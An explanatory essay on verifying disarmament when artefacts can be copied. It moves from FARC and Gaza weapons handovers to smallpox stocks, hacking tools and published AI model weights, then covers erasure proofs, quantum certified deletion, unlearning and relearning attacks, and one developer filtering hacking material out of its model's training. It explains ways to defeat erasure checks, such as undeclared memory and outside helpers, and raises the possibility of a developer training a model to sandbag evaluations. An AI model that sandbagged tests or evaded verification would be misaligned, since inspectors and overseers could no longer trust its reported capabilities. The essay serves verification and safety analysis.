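Soldiers kept finding caches in later years. Some FARC units had rejected the peace agreement and never handed anything over, and in August 2019 Iván Márquez, the group's former chief negotiator, announced a return to arms. A rifle held by these groups might be one the FARC hid in 2017, one a dissident unit kept, or one bought later. In all three cases, the UN's count of the weapons it received could still be accurate.

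### Gaza: who goes first?

The latest attempt concerns Hamas, the Palestinian armed group whose attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 started the war in Gaza. A ceasefire took effect in October 2025. On 30 July 2026, President Trump announced that the Board of Peace, the body created to carry out his Gaza plan, had reached a disarmament agreement with Hamas. Axios' *Trump touts "historic" agreement to disarm Hamas, rebuild Gaza* (2026) reported that the two sides would take reciprocal, independently verified steps over about seven to eight months.

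The text appears in The National's *Read Gaza Board of Peace's Hamas disarmament plan in full* (2026). It gives different bodies different jobs:

- The National Committee for the Administration of Gaza, made up of Palestinian technocrats, would govern the territory and collect and store the weapons.
- The International Verification Committee would certify that both sides had completed each phase before the next one began.
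- The International Stabilization Force would stand between Israeli troops and the areas under the Palestinian committee, and support the verification.

Heavy weapons, depots, weapons factories and tunnels would go through a timed process linked to a phased Israeli withdrawal. Rifles and pistols held by individuals would come under Palestinian licensing law. At the end, only the Palestinian committee would hold, store or control weapons in Gaza.

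Splitting the process into stages limits what either side can lose. If Hamas disarmed and Israel withdrew in ten equal stages, a side that took the benefit of one stage and gave nothing back would gain a tenth of the whole. If one side had to finish first, the other could gain everything and give nothing. Real stages are not equal, though. *Gaza deal explained* (Eichner and Halabi, 2026) reports a Board of Peace member as saying that Hamas would give the stabilization force the locations of tunnels and production sites. Hamas can't take that information back, and Israel still regularly strikes its positions. This is a severe case of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which information that verifies disarmament can also help the other side attack.

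The published text also contains no baseline declaration, so the verification committee has no agreed total to measure progress against. The Media Line's *What President Trump's Gaza Deal Actually Says About Hamas' Weapons* found no published estimate of the number of personal weapons. Large clans have been heavily armed for decades, and armed groups outside Hamas have about 3,000 fighters. The roadmap gives seats on the verification committee to the agreement's guarantors, the Board of Peace and the stabilization force, but it does not name individual members or specify what happens if they disagree or if someone blocks an inspection.

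Custody of the weapons is a separate dispute. The roadmap forbids handing them to Israel or any other non-Palestinian party. It requires the committee to "decommission and store" heavy weapons but leaves unclear whether the committee must destroy them. The source who spoke to Eichner and Halabi said the committee would keep them beyond Hamas's reach, under the stabilization force's supervision, while they were taken out of service. Israeli officials want the weapons handed to Israel or taken out of Gaza. An Egyptian security analyst told The Media Line that Israel's rejection of storage was the agreement's most important problem. Israel's objection has some force, because stored rockets can be put back into use.

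The dispute over who acts first has been a bigger obstacle to the plan so far. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In Trump Gaza deal, Hamas disarms, Israel withdraws* (2026) reported the day after publication that neither side wanted to go first. Under the roadmap, Hamas starts giving up heavy weapons only after Israel has met its remaining ceasefire obligations, the Palestinian committee has entered Gaza and the stabilization force has deployed. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu rejected this on 9 August and insisted that Hamas disarm completely before any Israeli withdrawal, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hamas says Israel's ISF approval must not distract from ceasefire*. Israel also refuses to admit the committee until Hamas begins to disarm.

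On 29 November Israel's security cabinet approved a small "pilot" deployment of the stabilization force. Israel described the force's only mission as disarming Hamas, but the roadmap assigns weapons collection to the Palestinian committee. Arab News' *Who will really govern Gaza as Israel clears limited multinational force?* noted that Israel had still not accepted the roadmap, and that the announcement did not specify when troops would arrive or how disarmament would work. Hamas says it remains committed to the agreement, but it wants Israel to observe the ceasefire and let in the committee and aid.

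The board has been losing patience with both sides. Its high representative for Gaza, Nickolay Mladenov, warned Netanyahu in a letter on 24 November that the board would give up its mandate if Israel did not meet its ceasefire commitments. Six days later he told the UN Security Council that Morocco, Kosovo and Albania had agreed to take part in the force, and that neither side could use the other's delay as an excuse, according to JNS's *Board of Peace briefs Trump on latest Gaza developments, Kushner says* (2026). *Israel to allow first batch of international peacekeepers into Gaza*, by Williams and Hodali, reports that the board thinks Hamas will need to see both the force and a new police service, approved by Israel, before it gives up heavy weapons.

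JNS's *Gaza administrative committee welcomes stabilization force arrangements* (2026) reported that on 2 December Ali Shaath, the head of the Palestinian committee, still hoped the new arrangements would let the committee start work inside Gaza. Until the committee does, nobody in Gaza has the authority to receive the first weapon under the roadmap, and the verification committee has no handover to certify.

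## Why is a copyable artefact harder to withdraw than a weapon?

If Hamas hands a rocket to the Palestinian committee in Gaza, it has one rocket fewer, but a company that hands over a computer file may have kept a copy. Weapon designs, virus cultures, hacking tools and AI model weights can all be copied to some degree, which weakens every method that inspectors use on physical stocks.

### What each method assumes

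Material accounting works because a state's reactors can make only a limited amount of plutonium. Copying a file takes only a little disk space and electricity, so no production total limits the number of copies. An owner who declares 20 copies and shows inspectors 20 may have made a 21st, and accounting would not reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes accounting for the use of AI chips instead, partly because stored data and algorithms take up so little space.

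Copying also leaves fewer traces than making plutonium. A computer may log that someone copied a file, but the owner often controls the log and can alter it. Training a large AI model is much more conspicuous than copying one, but nobody has to repeat the training to get a second copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the requirement for training a leading model at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do the calculations.

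Inspectors can fix a different tag to each warhead, even when the warheads share a design, but they can't tag copies of a file this way because the copies are identical. A tag on a hard drive identifies only the drive, and any identifying mark the owner writes into the file is copied with it. The owner could mark each copy differently, so that a leaked file would show which copy it came from, but inspectors still couldn't tell how many more copies someone had made from any marked copy.

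Continuity of knowledge has to begin before anyone could make a secret copy. For AI models that is very early because, as Barnett points out, developers normally train a model as many copies on different chips and save numerous intermediate versions. A later gap in the record is also harder to repair than it is for nuclear material. Inspectors could measure Iran's missing uranium again if it turned up, but if a company presented a missing hard drive, they could confirm that the file on it was intact but could not tell whether anyone had copied it.

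An empty site means less, too. A state that wants to bring warheads back to a base needs vehicles, guards and somewhere to store them. To refill an empty server, the owner needs a network connection. A file of 1.4 terabytes, about the size of a large AI model in compressed form, contains 11.2 trillion bits. Over a link that carries 10 billion bits a second, the transfer takes:

11.2 trillion / 10 billion = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

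### Why one surviving copy is enough

Removing 19 of a state's 20 warheads cuts its stock by 95 per cent, but the owner of a file who deletes 19 of 20 copies still has the whole file and can replace the deleted copies within a day.

Suppose investigators know that 20 copies exist, and that they find and delete each one with probability 0.95, independently of the rest. The chance that none survives is:

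0.95^20 = 36 per cent

If a search has a 95 per cent chance of finding each of 20 copies of a file, independently of the others, one copy survives on average. Inspectors who found warheads at the same rate would also miss one in 20, but they would still have achieved a large reduction. The file can be copied again from a single survivor, so there is a 64 per cent chance that the search has no lasting effect.

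| Number of copies | Chance that none survives if investigators find each with probability 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.004% | 37% |

To be 95 per cent sure of eliminating all 20 copies, investigators would need about a 99.7 per cent chance of finding each one.

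The chance that no copy survives depends heavily on the assumption that discoveries are independent, which is doubtful. Suppose investigators have a 95 per cent chance of obtaining a complete backup log that leads them to all 20 copies, and otherwise find nothing. Each copy still has a 95 per cent chance of discovery, but the chance that none survives rises from 36 to 95 per cent. If the owner instead leaves 19 copies on servers that investigators are certain to search, and hides the last on a drive they will never find, the average discovery rate is again 95 per cent, but the chance that none survives is zero.

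Careless duplication might resemble the first case, since ordinary backups leave records, but a deliberate cheat would aim for the second. The calculation also assumes the number of copies stays at 20 during the search, although anyone who still has one can make more.

Copying also removes a trade-off that normally restrains cheats. If each hidden warhead has a one-in-five chance of discovery, a state that hides ten runs an 89 per cent risk that at least one is found. Hiding only one cuts the risk to 20 per cent but leaves the state with a single warhead. A single hidden copy of a file gives its owner the full capability at the lower risk, so governments that tolerate small violations of a warhead limit can't treat one retained copy as a small violation.

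### Weapon designs

Nuclear programmes have always included some copyable artefacts. When the IAEA began checking South Africa's dismantled bombs in 1993, the government said it had already destroyed all the components, including drawings and computer software, according to an archived summary titled *South Africa*. Inspectors could check the uranium against records and measurements, but had no similar check for the drawings. Photocopying one would not have changed any figure in the plant's logs, and some of the 1,000 or so people who had worked on the programme presumably remembered parts of the design.

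This gap mattered less than it might have, because a bomb design is no use without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors eventually accounted for the uranium. South Africa also had chemical and biological weapons programmes, but Heinonen (2016) notes in *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* that only the nuclear programme's dismantlement was internationally verified. The unverified biological stocks would have been the easiest of the three to restore from a small sample.

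### Smallpox in a cardboard box

A virus culture is a physical object, but a laboratory with one vial can grow more. After smallpox was eradicated, governments tried to deal with this by keeping the virus in fewer places. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* counts 75 laboratories with stocks in 1975 and two by 1984, one in the Soviet Union and one in the United States. Russia and the United States still have these stocks. The World Health Organization's *Biosafety inspection reports* list its visits to the Russian repository in November 2025 and the American one in April and May 2026. These visits check that the two known stocks are secure, but they can't show whether there is a third.

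A third stock of smallpox virus existed for decades. On 1 July 2014, a scientist from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was clearing a shared cold room near Washington that he or she had used since 1992, and opened some cardboard boxes at the back of a shelf. The 12 boxes held 327 vials, six of them labelled as smallpox virus. Overnight tests confirmed that smallpox DNA was present, according to Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH*.

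An internal review by the FDA (2016) could not establish who had made the vials. The labels dated from about 1946 to 1964 and the building went up in 1968, so someone must have moved the boxes in, but the review found no record of who or when. Nobody was responsible for the room as a whole. The agency had not made a complete inventory in 1980, when laboratories were giving up their smallpox stocks, or in 2003, when a federal programme to control dangerous pathogens took effect. The official account of the virus's location had therefore been wrong for more than 30 years, apparently without anyone lying.

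WHO officials watched the six vials being destroyed in February 2015. They could confirm that those vials were gone, but not whether anyone had taken a sample decades earlier.

Governments have made similar mistakes with rinderpest, an eradicated cattle disease. In a 2014 survey described in *Identifying and Reducing Remaining Stocks of Rinderpest Virus*, 23 of 173 countries reported having stocks of the virus or related material. One of the 150 that reported none later discovered some. An inspector who found such a stock could not assume that the government had meant to hide it.

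In 2018 a Canadian team reported building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered from a company. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* (Meyer, Ehmann and Smith, 2020) reports that the work cost about $100,000 and took around six months. It concludes that destroying all remaining smallpox stocks, including any secret ones, could no longer rule out the virus's return. The smallpox genetic sequence is information that scientists published years ago.

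Until then, many people had thought a virus of this kind infeasible to build because its genome is so large, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The experiment led the US government and companies that make DNA to consider how to strengthen their screening of orders. Inspectors can't count copies of a published sequence, but companies can refuse to make the DNA.

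### Hacking tools

Offensive cyber tools are software and, unlike a vial, have no physical form. EternalBlue, a tool widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, broke into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online. If the agency had then deleted its own copy, others would still have had the tool. A month later, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

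But a hacking tool, unlike a warhead, can lose its value when its targets are repaired. Microsoft had released a fix in March for the flaw that EternalBlue used, and the tool could not enter a computer through that flaw once the fix was installed. The attack spread because many owners had not installed it. For a tool like this, counting repaired computers may be a better way to measure the remaining danger than searching for copies.

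### Why nobody can recall published weights

On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The weights are 2.8 trillion numbers that take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed from 16 bits per number to four, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese technology report. The compressed version fits on a portable drive.

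If Moonshot decided that it had made a mistake, it could ask Hugging Face to remove the files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes removal as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but says there is no way to roll back all the copies. Determined users can get the model from someone who saved it or posted it elsewhere. Websites could block files that match the original's hash, but changing a single number in the weights would produce a different hash.

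Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot's licence also lets people use, modify and redistribute the model's weights, with some conditions for large businesses. Even if only 1,000 people had downloaded the weights and each was 99.9 per cent likely to delete every copy on request, the chance that no copy survived would be just 37 per cent. This calculation leaves out anyone who got the weights from those 1,000 people.

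A company that runs a model only on its own servers can correct a fault or switch the model off for everyone. Once it publishes the weights, it can't make users install a correction, so it has to remove any dangerous ability before release. As a precaution, Moonshot left material on cyberattacks out of K3.1 Pro's training data, but Metro Libre reports that the model still solved 81 per cent of the problems in one hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version.

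Barnett thinks the authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading further if a developer has shared them with only a few organisations, although verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests keeping the weights inside a closely monitored data centre. Proving that a developer has erased its copies is a separate technical problem, which Barnett describes as unsolved.

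### What a surviving copy still needs

A file on a forgotten drive does no harm by itself. Someone needs the equipment and skill to use it, and by then it may be out of date. This is a good reason not to treat every surviving copy as a disaster, but it applies much better to some capabilities than to others:

| Surviving copy | What its holder still needs | Effect of time |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon design | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, engineers and workshops | Little, since an old design can still work |
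| Smallpox virus | A laboratory and people trained to handle viruses | Fewer people are immune, but vaccines and drugs have improved |
| Hacking tool | A computer and a target with the flaw | Large, once owners repair the flaw |
| AI model weights | Several AI chips for limited use, thousands for mass use | The lead over newer models shrinks, but the abilities remain |

The argument is strongest for nuclear designs, because the missing ingredient is scarce and inspectors know how to measure it. It is much weaker for smallpox. The forgotten vials needed only a cold room and still contained viral DNA after at least 50 years. Meyer and colleagues also point out that countries stopped vaccinating decades ago, so a growing share of the world's population has no immunity. However, the United States approved the first drug against smallpox in 2018.

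AI models fall somewhere in between. IT之家 notes that K3.1 Pro is too large for an ordinary home computer, so a copy on someone's laptop is not much of a threat. But eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each could hold the compressed weights with a little room to spare, and a company or government could easily hide that many. Baker and colleagues also doubt that whistleblowers or interviews would reliably expose such a small operation, because it needs few people, and its electricity use could fall within the margin of error of inspectors' sensors.

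A shortage of chips is a bigger obstacle when the harm depends on scale. Eight chips can't serve millions of users or run an enormous team of AI agents, so controls on chips could limit those uses even if the weights survived. Such controls would do much less to stop one group from using the model for a single dangerous project.

Ageing helps most when governments worry about a rival's lead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that advanced models with published weights tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. If a government secretly kept a closed model, everyone might therefore be able to download one as good a year later. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't lose that ability when a better model appears, and it becomes less dangerous only if defences improve.

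The holder can also update an old copy. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported, and made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. Anyone else with enough chips and expertise could also train K3 further.

Even if every copy of a model disappeared, someone might soon be able to train another with the same abilities. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that took 10,000 chips to train could be matched three years later with about 370 of the same chips running for the same length of time.

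## Can the deletion of digital copies be proved?

A government may want proof that a company has deleted a model even if other developers could match it within three years, because deletion would still gain that time. Under certain conditions, computer scientists can prove that a particular device no longer holds its old data, but they can't prove that no copy remains on any other device. Governments, companies and victims of theft have therefore mostly relied on written promises.

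### Filling the memory until nothing else fits

An inspector can't confirm that a file is gone by asking the computer to list its files, because the owner may have programmed it to leave one out. A proof of secure erasure avoids this problem by filling the whole memory with something else. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, analyse a simple version:

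1. The inspector generates random data exactly as large as the device's memory and sends it over.
2. The device stores the data, which overwrites whatever was there.
3. The inspector picks blocks of the data at random and asks the device to return them.
4. The inspector checks that each answer is right and arrived within a time limit.

Random data has no pattern, so the device can't compress it to make room for anything else.

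Suppose the memory holds 100 blocks and the owner wants to keep a secret file that takes up five. The device can then store only 95 blocks of the random data, and each question has a 5 per cent chance of asking for a missing one. If a block is 32 bits long, the device would guess it correctly about once in four billion tries. Ignoring lucky guesses, the chance of surviving r questions is:

0.95^r

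That is 4.6 per cent after 60 questions and 1 per cent after 90.

The method works well for large files. On a server with 100 terabytes of storage, keeping the 1.4 terabytes of compressed weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro would leave no room for 1.4 per cent of the random data, and 327 questions would reveal this with 99 per cent confidence. Sending the random data would take about 22 hours at 10 billion bits a second.

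A one-megabyte hacking tool would displace only a hundred-millionth of the data on the same server, so the inspector would need to ask about 300 million questions for 95 per cent confidence. Demanding all the data back would be simpler. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) notes that this is enough to prove erasure if nobody else can interfere.

Bursuc and colleagues also designed a version that avoids the long transfer. The inspector sends a short random seed, from which the device calculates enough values to fill its memory. Each value depends on others in a pattern that makes a missing value slow to recalculate, so a device that has discarded some will answer late. They proved that this erases all but a small proportion of the memory. The proof for an earlier protocol of this kind covered only a thirty-second of the memory.

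### Hidden memory and outside help

The inspector has to know how much memory the device has. If a server has 102 terabytes of storage and its owner declares only 100, it can store all the random data and still keep the model.

Even when nobody is cheating, ordinary flash drives can hold data that the computer cannot see. They usually contain several per cent more storage than they report, and when a computer overwrites a file, the drive often writes the new data elsewhere and leaves the old data in place for a while. An extra 5 per cent on 100 terabytes of storage could hold three copies of the compressed K3.1 Pro.

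*Schemes for Privacy Data Destruction in a NAND Flash Memory* (2020) calls for searching the blocks that a drive no longer lists as in use and clearing its temporary memory. Reading every physical block is the most reliable check, according to *Security of IoT Device* (2022), but it is too slow and expensive to recommend in practice. Inspectors could watch the owner shred the drives instead, though the owner would lose the hardware.

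The device must also answer without using another computer. Otherwise it could keep the secret file, forward the random data to a second computer, and pass each question on to that computer. Most earlier software-only designs assumed that inspectors had cut off all communication, for example by jamming radio signals or putting the device in a metal enclosure.

Bursuc and colleagues replace this requirement with the time limit. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so if the device has one microsecond to answer, a helper more than 150 metres away can't receive the question and reply in time.

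This suits the small, cheap devices it was designed for better than a data centre, where a helper could be in the next rack. A hard disk may also need five milliseconds to find a block. If inspectors allow that long for an answer, a signal could travel about 1,000 km through optical fibre, enough to reach a helper up to 500 km away and come back, so inspectors would do better to unplug the server from its network.

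### Certified deletion with quantum states

A proof of erasure can't show that nobody copied the file beforehand. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, found a way to rule out such copying for an encrypted message. They compare it to lending someone a locked safe without the key. A borrower who returns the safe unopened can't read its contents, even after getting the key.

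Unlike with the safe, the borrower of an ordinary encrypted file can return one copy and keep another. Quantum states can't in general be copied, which is known as the no-cloning principle.

In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the sender puts part of the information needed to read the message into particles such as photons. Measuring these particles one way reveals the information, and measuring them another way destroys it. The sender also mixes in check particles, which give a predictable result only when measured the second way, and doesn't reveal which ones they are. To delete the message, the receiver measures every particle the second way and reports the results.

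A receiver who had secretly used the first measurement would have to guess the results for the check particles, with a 50 per cent chance of getting each one right. With 20 check particles, the chance of getting them all right is:

(1/2)^20 ≈ 1 in a million

The original scheme needs a new secret key for every message, at least as long as the message, so encrypting K3.1 Pro would take more than a terabyte of key. Later designs relax some of the requirements. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) describes versions in which anyone can encrypt with a published key, including one where the two sides exchange only ordinary, non-quantum messages. *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026) notes that the public-key schemes assume certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

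The scheme cannot prove the deletion of a file that someone has already held in ordinary form. The no-cloning principle protects quantum states, but AI chips work with ordinary bits, so anyone who decrypts a model to run it can save a copy. The scheme could certify the deletion of a backup that nobody had ever unlocked, but not of a model that a company had trained or used.

### One device or every device

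Suppose a company copies a model to a portable drive on Monday, and inspectors run a perfect proof of erasure on its server on Tuesday. The server passes because it is empty, but the company still has the model on the drive and can use it to replace every deleted copy.

A proof of erasure shows that one device holds no copy, but not whether a copy exists elsewhere. Inspectors could repeat the test on every device they know about, but they would still need to know that their list of devices was complete. A company can promise in writing to delete every copy, but the promise is reliable only if the company is honest and knows where all the copies are.

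### The certificates Facebook accepted

The Cambridge Analytica affair shows that a signed promise to delete data may prove little. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, built a personality quiz app that collected data about tens of millions of Facebook users and passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this from press reports in December 2015, according to the OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator. It removed the app and demanded written confirmation that everyone who had received the data had destroyed it. According to Facebook (2018), Cambridge Analytica, Kogan and Christopher Wylie, a former contractor for the consultancy, all certified that they had destroyed the data.

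Facebook sent in forensic auditors only in March 2018, after it received reports that some of the data still existed. Facebook's *Pursuing Forensic Audits to Investigate Cambridge Analytica Claims* (2018) says the consultancy promised the auditors full access, Kogan agreed verbally and Wylie declined. The auditors soon stood down at the request of Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which wanted to search the premises itself.

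The ICO obtained warrants and examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported finding data that appeared to come from Kogan's company and Cambridge Analytica in several places, including servers and personal Gmail accounts. It also found evidence that staff at two universities and at Wylie's company, Eunoia Technologies, had received the data. Investigators couldn't always tell whether the data had come from Kogan's app, and some devices were encrypted or damaged.

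These finds cast serious doubt on the certificates but don't establish who broke a promise. In VICE's *Cambridge Analytica researcher says the Facebook data is still out there*, Kogan said that he had deleted his own copy but that somebody else had not. Someone can also sign a certificate honestly after forgetting a copy in an email attachment, much as the American laboratory forgot its smallpox vials.

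At the end of its investigation, the ICO required the people it had contacted to certify that they had deleted the data they held. Even a regulator with search warrants therefore had to rely partly on the kind of promise that had failed Facebook. For AggregateIQ, a company linked to Cambridge Analytica, the ICO had more than a promise, because it received confirmation of the deletion after Canadian authorities had finished their own investigation.

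### What police found on LockBit's servers

The ransomware group LockBit supplied software to other hackers, known as affiliates, who broke into organisations, stole their files and demanded money. Victims who paid were told that the group would delete the stolen data.

In February 2024 police from several countries took over LockBit's systems and found data belonging to victims who had paid, according to the National Crime Agency's *NCA leads international investigation targeting world's most harmful ransomware group*. The British agency later concluded that the group did not routinely delete data after payment. *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them* (2024) reports that even the affiliates didn't know this, so some may have passed on the promise to delete data in good faith.

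Few inspectors will have as much access as the police had. The police obtained the platform's source code and records of its payments and its negotiations with victims, so they could study how the system handled stolen files as well as search for the files themselves.

Finding data from one victim who had paid was enough to disprove the promise of deletion. If the police had found no such data on the servers, they still couldn't have confirmed that it had been deleted, because an affiliate might have kept a copy elsewhere.

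### Orders to delete algorithms

American regulators have ordered companies to delete AI models as well as data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, reasons that a company that keeps a model trained on improperly obtained data still benefits from that data. In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had already stopped operating, to destroy the algorithms it had derived from Facebook users' information, as Gesser, Rubin and Gressel recount.

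In January 2021 the FTC reached a settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The company had 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had built with the pictures. A year later the company, by then called Paravision, said in a compliance report that it had done so. The law firm Mintz (2024) thinks this report shows that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms.

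That conclusion is too strong, because the confirmation came from the company itself, and a false report could have looked the same as a true one. Paravision had good reason to tell the truth, since lying to a regulator could bring heavy penalties, and it may well have deleted everything.

In 2022 the FTC imposed a similar order and a $1.5 million penalty on Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) suggests that such orders may become standard even when models are not the real issue in a case. A regulator that doesn't know what models a company has built will find it hard to tell whether the company has deleted them all.

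These cases can't show how often people keep their promises to delete data. Investigators searched Cambridge Analytica and LockBit because they already suspected wrongdoing, and a company that deletes its files as promised rarely makes the news. But in both cases the assurances came into doubt only through outside information, when Facebook received reports that some of the data still existed and when police took over LockBit's servers.

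### Removing an ability and keeping the model

A developer might want to remove one dangerous ability without deleting the whole model. It could train a new model on data that excludes the dangerous material, but that is expensive. Unlearning, which trains the existing model a little further to make it worse at a chosen subject, is cheaper. One method reverses the usual training, so that correct answers become less likely.

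Suppose a model could answer questions about making a pathogen but fails all of them after unlearning. It may have lost the knowledge, or the knowledge may still be in the weights but no longer be drawn out by those questions. Researchers try to tell which by using a relearning attack, in which they train the model on a small part of the material it was meant to forget and check whether the rest comes back.

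Deeb and Roger designed a clear version of this test in 2024. They retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and then asked about others. The models couldn't have learned the second group from the first, so any facts they recovered from it must have still been in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88 per cent.

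Later results were not much more encouraging. The same paper cites Fan and colleagues (2025), who found that harmless training on unrelated tasks could accidentally undo unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies sentence structure as a hidden cause. Training a model on questions about one set of fictional authors can bring back answers about another set if the questions are structured the same way.

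Newer unlearning methods make forgotten material harder to recover. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with standard methods recovered the material quickly, while a new method slowed the recovery but did less well than retraining from scratch. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) made models forget a tenth of a dataset, then retrained them on a tenth of what they had forgotten. The researchers measured how much of an answer a model had to be given before it could complete the rest. On this measure, the best version stayed close to a model that had never seen the forgotten material.

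That result is promising, but the attack was limited. Someone who has the weights can train for longer, use more of the material or try another technique. A successful attack shows that the knowledge was still there, but failed attacks don't prove it is gone, because another might work. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) cites papers arguing that current tests underestimate how much can be recovered, and that unlearning alone can't control what people make a published model produce. Even if the knowledge had been completely removed, someone could use a textbook to train the model on the subject again.

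### What Moonshot cut from its model

Leaving dangerous material out of training should be harder to reverse than unlearning, because the model never learns it. Moonshot took this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot noticed that its model was getting better at breaking into software as training went on. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage where the model learns by attempting tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming material.

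Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had up to three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. The scores come from Maier, Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and IT之家:

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
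|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3, from another Chinese developer | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot compared two versions of the same model, so the 9.5-point difference is reasonable evidence that the cuts had an effect. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the published version still scored 47.7 points higher than K3, which is 83 per cent of the 57.2 points the new model would have gained without the cuts.

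An attacker could make up much of the difference by trying more often. Suppose every task is equally hard and each attempt is independent. If the published model solves 81 per cent of tasks within three attempts, its chance of failing a single attempt is:

0.19^(1/3) = 0.575

With four attempts it would solve 1 − 0.575^4, or 89 per cent, of tasks, and with five it would solve 94 per cent. On these assumptions, an attacker would need one or two extra attempts to make up for the cuts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this with the hardest ones.

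Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It did not claim to have made the model harmless, and it argued that open models also help defenders find flaws in their own software. IT之家 lists K3.1 Pro at 74.7 per cent on ExploitBench, another hacking test, behind GPT-6 Astra at 100 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 91. This supports Moonshot's claim that closed models remained ahead.

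It is less clear which open model is strongest. DeepSeek's model beat K3.1 Pro in Moonshot's own test, but Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro the highest score of any open-weight model on its hacking tests. Artificial Analysis also found that K3.1 Pro never refused a question on safety grounds. Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking skills but doesn't stop it as long as general programming ability keeps improving.

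Other Chinese developers have taken similar steps. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship model without publishing the weights.

### What a lower score means

A test score shows what a model did with particular tools, instructions and a particular budget, and someone with better tools may get more out of the same weights. A high score therefore proves that a model has an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one. In December 2026, when two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the institute warned that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve the results, according to Help Net Security's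 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Who gives the test also matters, because a company that wants to look safe could choose lenient conditions or train its model to do badly on the expected questions. There is no sign that Moonshot did this, and it published an unflattering result. But an inspector checking a declared withdrawal would want to choose the questions and try retraining the model on the missing material. Anyone who has downloaded K3.1 Pro can also try this retraining, because descriptions of software flaws are widely available.

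Removing an ability from one version of a model also leaves other versions unchanged. Moonshot could report a score of 90.5 per cent only because it had trained a version without the cuts. Publishing the weaker version did not delete the stronger one, and outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot still has it.

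## What can inspectors check when copies cannot be counted?

If Moonshot has kept the stronger version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it still needs chips to run that version. The main proposals for verifying AI agreements start from this need for chips. Inspectors can't count the copies of a file, but they may be able to track the specialised chips that train and run AI models, because only a few factories can make them.

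The problem then looks more like nuclear accounting. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors confirm that a country uses its AI chips as declared and has no hidden data centres or collections of chips. These are the same tests of correctness and completeness that apply to warhead declarations. The proposal covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it might detect the training of a leading model but not someone running a stolen one on eight chips.

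### Following chips from the factory

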